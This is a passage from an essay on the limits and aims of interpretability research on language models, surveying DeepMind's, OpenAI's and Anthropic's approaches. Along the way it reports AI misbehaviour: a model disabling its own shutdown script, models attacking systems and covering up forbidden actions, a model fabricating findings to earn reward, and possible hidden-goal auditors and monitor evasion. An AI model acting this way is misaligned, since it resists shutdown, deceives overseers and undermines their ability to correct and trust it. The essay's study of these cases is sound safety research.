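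That test kept pieces of the model's own weights, though, and a written explanation is much less exact. Its errors may not be random either. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error. There is no reason to expect the errors from several missing concepts to cancel out. Even in AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, researchers could not keep track of the errors in their approximations.

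### Half a trillion pairs

Explaining every feature would still leave the ways they interact. A model with a million features has

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 999{,}999}{2} \approx 500 \text{ billion}$$

pairs of them. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need about 950,000 years, and some behaviours depend on three or more features at once.

Most of these pairs never matter, because few features are active at the same time. If 200 are active at one position in a text, they form only 19,900 pairs. Goodfire's small model was about this sparse. But sparsity doesn't always make the problem manageable. The largest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 286,000 neurons per token, which form about 41 billion pairs.

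Researchers can also examine fewer interactions by treating related parts as a group. The connections of one curve detector largely predict those of the others in its family. Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind a single fact tend to represent related concepts. A researcher may therefore be able to describe their joint contribution without examining every pair.

Rare combinations of features are harder to identify because researchers looking for meaningful connections often give more weight to features that occur together in ordinary text. A trigger made of features that almost never occur together would look like one of the many connections that serve no purpose.

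### More detail than a person can hold

Large language models have learned an enormous amount of detail about the world, and a full account of a model would have to include it. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that, for this reason, no person could ever understand a model well enough to answer every question about it. The commenter then considered the easier goal of looking up the relevant details for one question at a time. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the answer is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it.

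Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model does, developers should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They quote the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

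This argument doesn't hold for every network. The modular-addition transformer has many thousands of parameters, yet a short trigonometric formula does the same task slightly better. The argument is more convincing for knowledge that has no short description, such as which country each town is in. Even then, an explanation of how the model looks up a town's country doesn't have to list all the towns.

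Exceptions are a more serious difficulty. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers. Compressing the model into its main features loses these cases, which are often where the model fails. The DeepMind team similarly thinks that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes so far seem to have come from the legible structure. The team is willing to ignore the heuristics or put limits on their effects, even if this means its understanding will always be incomplete.

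Local explanations might also fail to combine. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician, asked whether researchers could divide all the relevant inputs into small sets, find a valid explanation for each set, and still have no explanation that covers them all. In a mild example of the problem, Othello-GPT may find legal moves by different methods early and late in a game, so a full explanation would have to describe both the methods and when the model switches between them. The mathematician is studying the question with sheaves, a mathematical tool for working out when local information fits together into a whole.

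### Behaviour spread over many steps

An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent also runs programs and acts on the results. The model usually samples each token at random from its probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. One unlikely early choice can therefore change the rest of the task. Sampling also blocks gradients, which many interpretability methods use to trace effects backwards through the computation.

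Sometimes a long behaviour depends on only a few decisions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project in which Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token, and found the main differences at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders what it has just written. When the base model was made to continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at reconsidering too. Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that the base model already had this skill but was bad at using it at the right time.

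To test this, they had the base model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. At those points, a steering vector made the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This explains a difference in how well the two models solve whole problems, which few interpretability results do, but it doesn't explain how the base model backtracks or how the reasoning model detects when backtracking is needed.

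The text that a model writes can also make a long task easier to explain, because it records many of the intermediate steps. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers did not need to look at its activations to test this explanation. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

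This approach depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers are also trying to summarise activations over longer stretches of text. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average over whole turns of a conversation. An average is much shorter than the full record, but it loses the order of events, which may matter when explaining why an agent changed its plan.

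### Is a language model like the weather?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these difficulties all arise because language models are complex systems. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections, and behave in ways that a few of the same parts would not. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by measuring what each neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with patterns across many neurons, such as a direction for honesty, and use them to monitor and change the model's behaviour.

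They also argue that the bottom-up approach has a poor record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. These components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

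The weather analogy is imperfect, however, because neurons are not interchangeable in the way that molecules of the same gas are. Averages such as temperature and pressure contain most of what a forecaster needs, but training gives neurons different functions, so an average over all of them would reveal very little about the model's behaviour. Genes may be a better comparison. Most human traits depend on many genes, but a change in a single gene can cause a disease.

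Some components do have large effects on a model's behaviour. Removing the induction heads from two small models left them no better than chance at learning a pattern from the prompt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also cites work in which researchers stopped models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from their activations.

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a behaviour to an interaction between features. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm were active on the key side of some attention heads, and a refusal feature was active on the query side. Together they reduced the heads' attention to the correct answer.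 Steering against this one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

This recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy, so the feature clearly matters. The recovery is weaker evidence for the rest of the mechanism, since suppressing refusal might have helped even if attention had played no part. Goel and colleagues chose this setting because it was simple. Single components can explain large effects in such cases, but we can't infer from them how much of a model's behaviour works this way. Some of these cases, such as the refusal direction, also come from the kind of top-down research that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

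### DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team was disappointed by the field's progress and expected several obstacles to remain, including reconstruction error, self-repair and the growing use of sampling and tools. It also doubted that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough for frontier use.

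The team now starts with a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) safe, then chooses a "proxy task" that measures progress towards that goal on current models. For example, if the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in one existing model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

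The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress mostly by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. It did not know how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what people could do with an autoencoder once the error was low enough. Practical tests showed that autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things but often worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what to look for. For example, when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best method used a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

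A proxy task can be misleading. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceived people more carefully.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more fundamental criticism in the comments. He argued that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Ngo did not deny that they might, but objected that people who use methods without understanding them are relying on luck, whereas with a scientific explanation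 they could predict whether a method will work.

The team's own example partly supports Ngo, because the work on Sonnet 4.5 did not begin with a proxy task. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's group at Anthropic started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They tried many directions, and several stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing how it behaved. Lindsey considers practical tasks useful for checking a finding at the end but not very helpful while looking for one. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should work like this, but recommends that most explore for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that could confirm their ideas.

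Judging research by practical results can also discourage work that increases understanding. A method might perform worse than a simple prompt even though it reveals something true about a model, and one that performs better might add nothing to researchers' understanding. The team responds that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to predict the effect of an intervention. This is a good answer if researchers choose such tasks. But predicting the effect of one intervention is much easier than explaining a model's overall behaviour, so the programme could succeed by its own standards without producing that explanation.

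### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can give a wrong picture. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would help in the same way with questions that behaviour alone can't easily settle, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

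His other argument is about future models, which may be very different from current ones. Someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it works can't predict when it will break again. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

Gao agrees that the field needs measurable goals, but he would measure the explanations themselves. He would test features by replacing activations with ones simulated from the features' descriptions, and test circuits by causal scrubbing or something stricter. He sees a problem with incentives, because a simple circuit that passes a hard test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easy test. He hopes better measures could lead to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that researchers would learn from studying it how to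 build an interpretable GPT-2.

The commenter who doubted that a person could hold all of a model's detail in mind also doubted that "full understanding" is a clear goal. If it only means having better evidence than other methods provide, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. The commenter still wanted this research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to new kinds of AI.

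Another commenter argued for continuing because a deeper explanation might be harder for a model to evade. If developers use a signal from a model's activations to decide how to train it, training may favour models that hide the signal. A deeper explanation could also help developers correct the cause of a problem instead of training against its symptoms. These advantages are plausible, but nobody can test them on a large model until someone has explained one that deeply. Gao himself says that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

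### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic was the best-known supporter of the ambitious aim. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He said recent breakthroughs had convinced him that this effort was on the right track.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the interpretability team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey attributes the change more to new demands than to the failure of earlier methods. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. It also expects to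 need to monitor models' internals as they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

This puts Anthropic closer to DeepMind's position, but the ambitious programme still has supporters. Cammarata says his improved version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and he thinks the field's prospects are far better than he had feared. OpenAI has held talks with Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, about a possible acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

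### Handing the work to AI systems

Some of the obstacles come from the amount of labour required. AI agents already do some of this work, such as describing neurons and auditing models for hidden behaviours. Cammarata wants to test explanations of neurons and circuits with experiments "at agentic scale", meaning far more than people could run.

Using AI agents helps more with explaining parts than with explaining interactions. If an agent needs one minute per feature, a thousand agents could examine a million features in about 17 hours. Examining every pair of features at the same speed would take them about 950 years. Agents would still need a theory of which interactions to examine, just as human researchers do.

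People would also have to trust the agents. An agent may make honest mistakes, such as inventing details, as natural language autoencoders do. It may also learn to produce whatever its training rewards, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it manufactured alarming findings. An auditor with hidden goals could leave out a real problem, and if another AI system checked that auditor, people would have to trust the second system instead.

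Researchers can avoid some of this by checking an explanation without relying on the agent that wrote it, for example by changing the model's activations and seeing whether the predicted effect occurs. The compact proofs for small networks go further, because a bad explanation would make the guarantee weaker but not false. No one has such a proof for a large model, and experiments cover only the inputs that researchers or their agents try.

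A correct explanation might still be too long for any person to follow, as the Alignment Research Center's explanations could be. People who used such an explanation through a computer would arguably understand the network, if understanding means being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms. The commenter on Gao's post described a stricter standard, in which a person can answer questions about the model without passing them to another system.

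Which idea is more suitable depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know how often a model will fail can use a reliable estimate without following the calculation. But someone who must judge whether a model behaved well for good reasons needs to know those reasons. An AI system could provide a short summary and expand any part on request, but people would have to know which parts to ask about, and a summary is most likely to omit the exceptions that cause failures.
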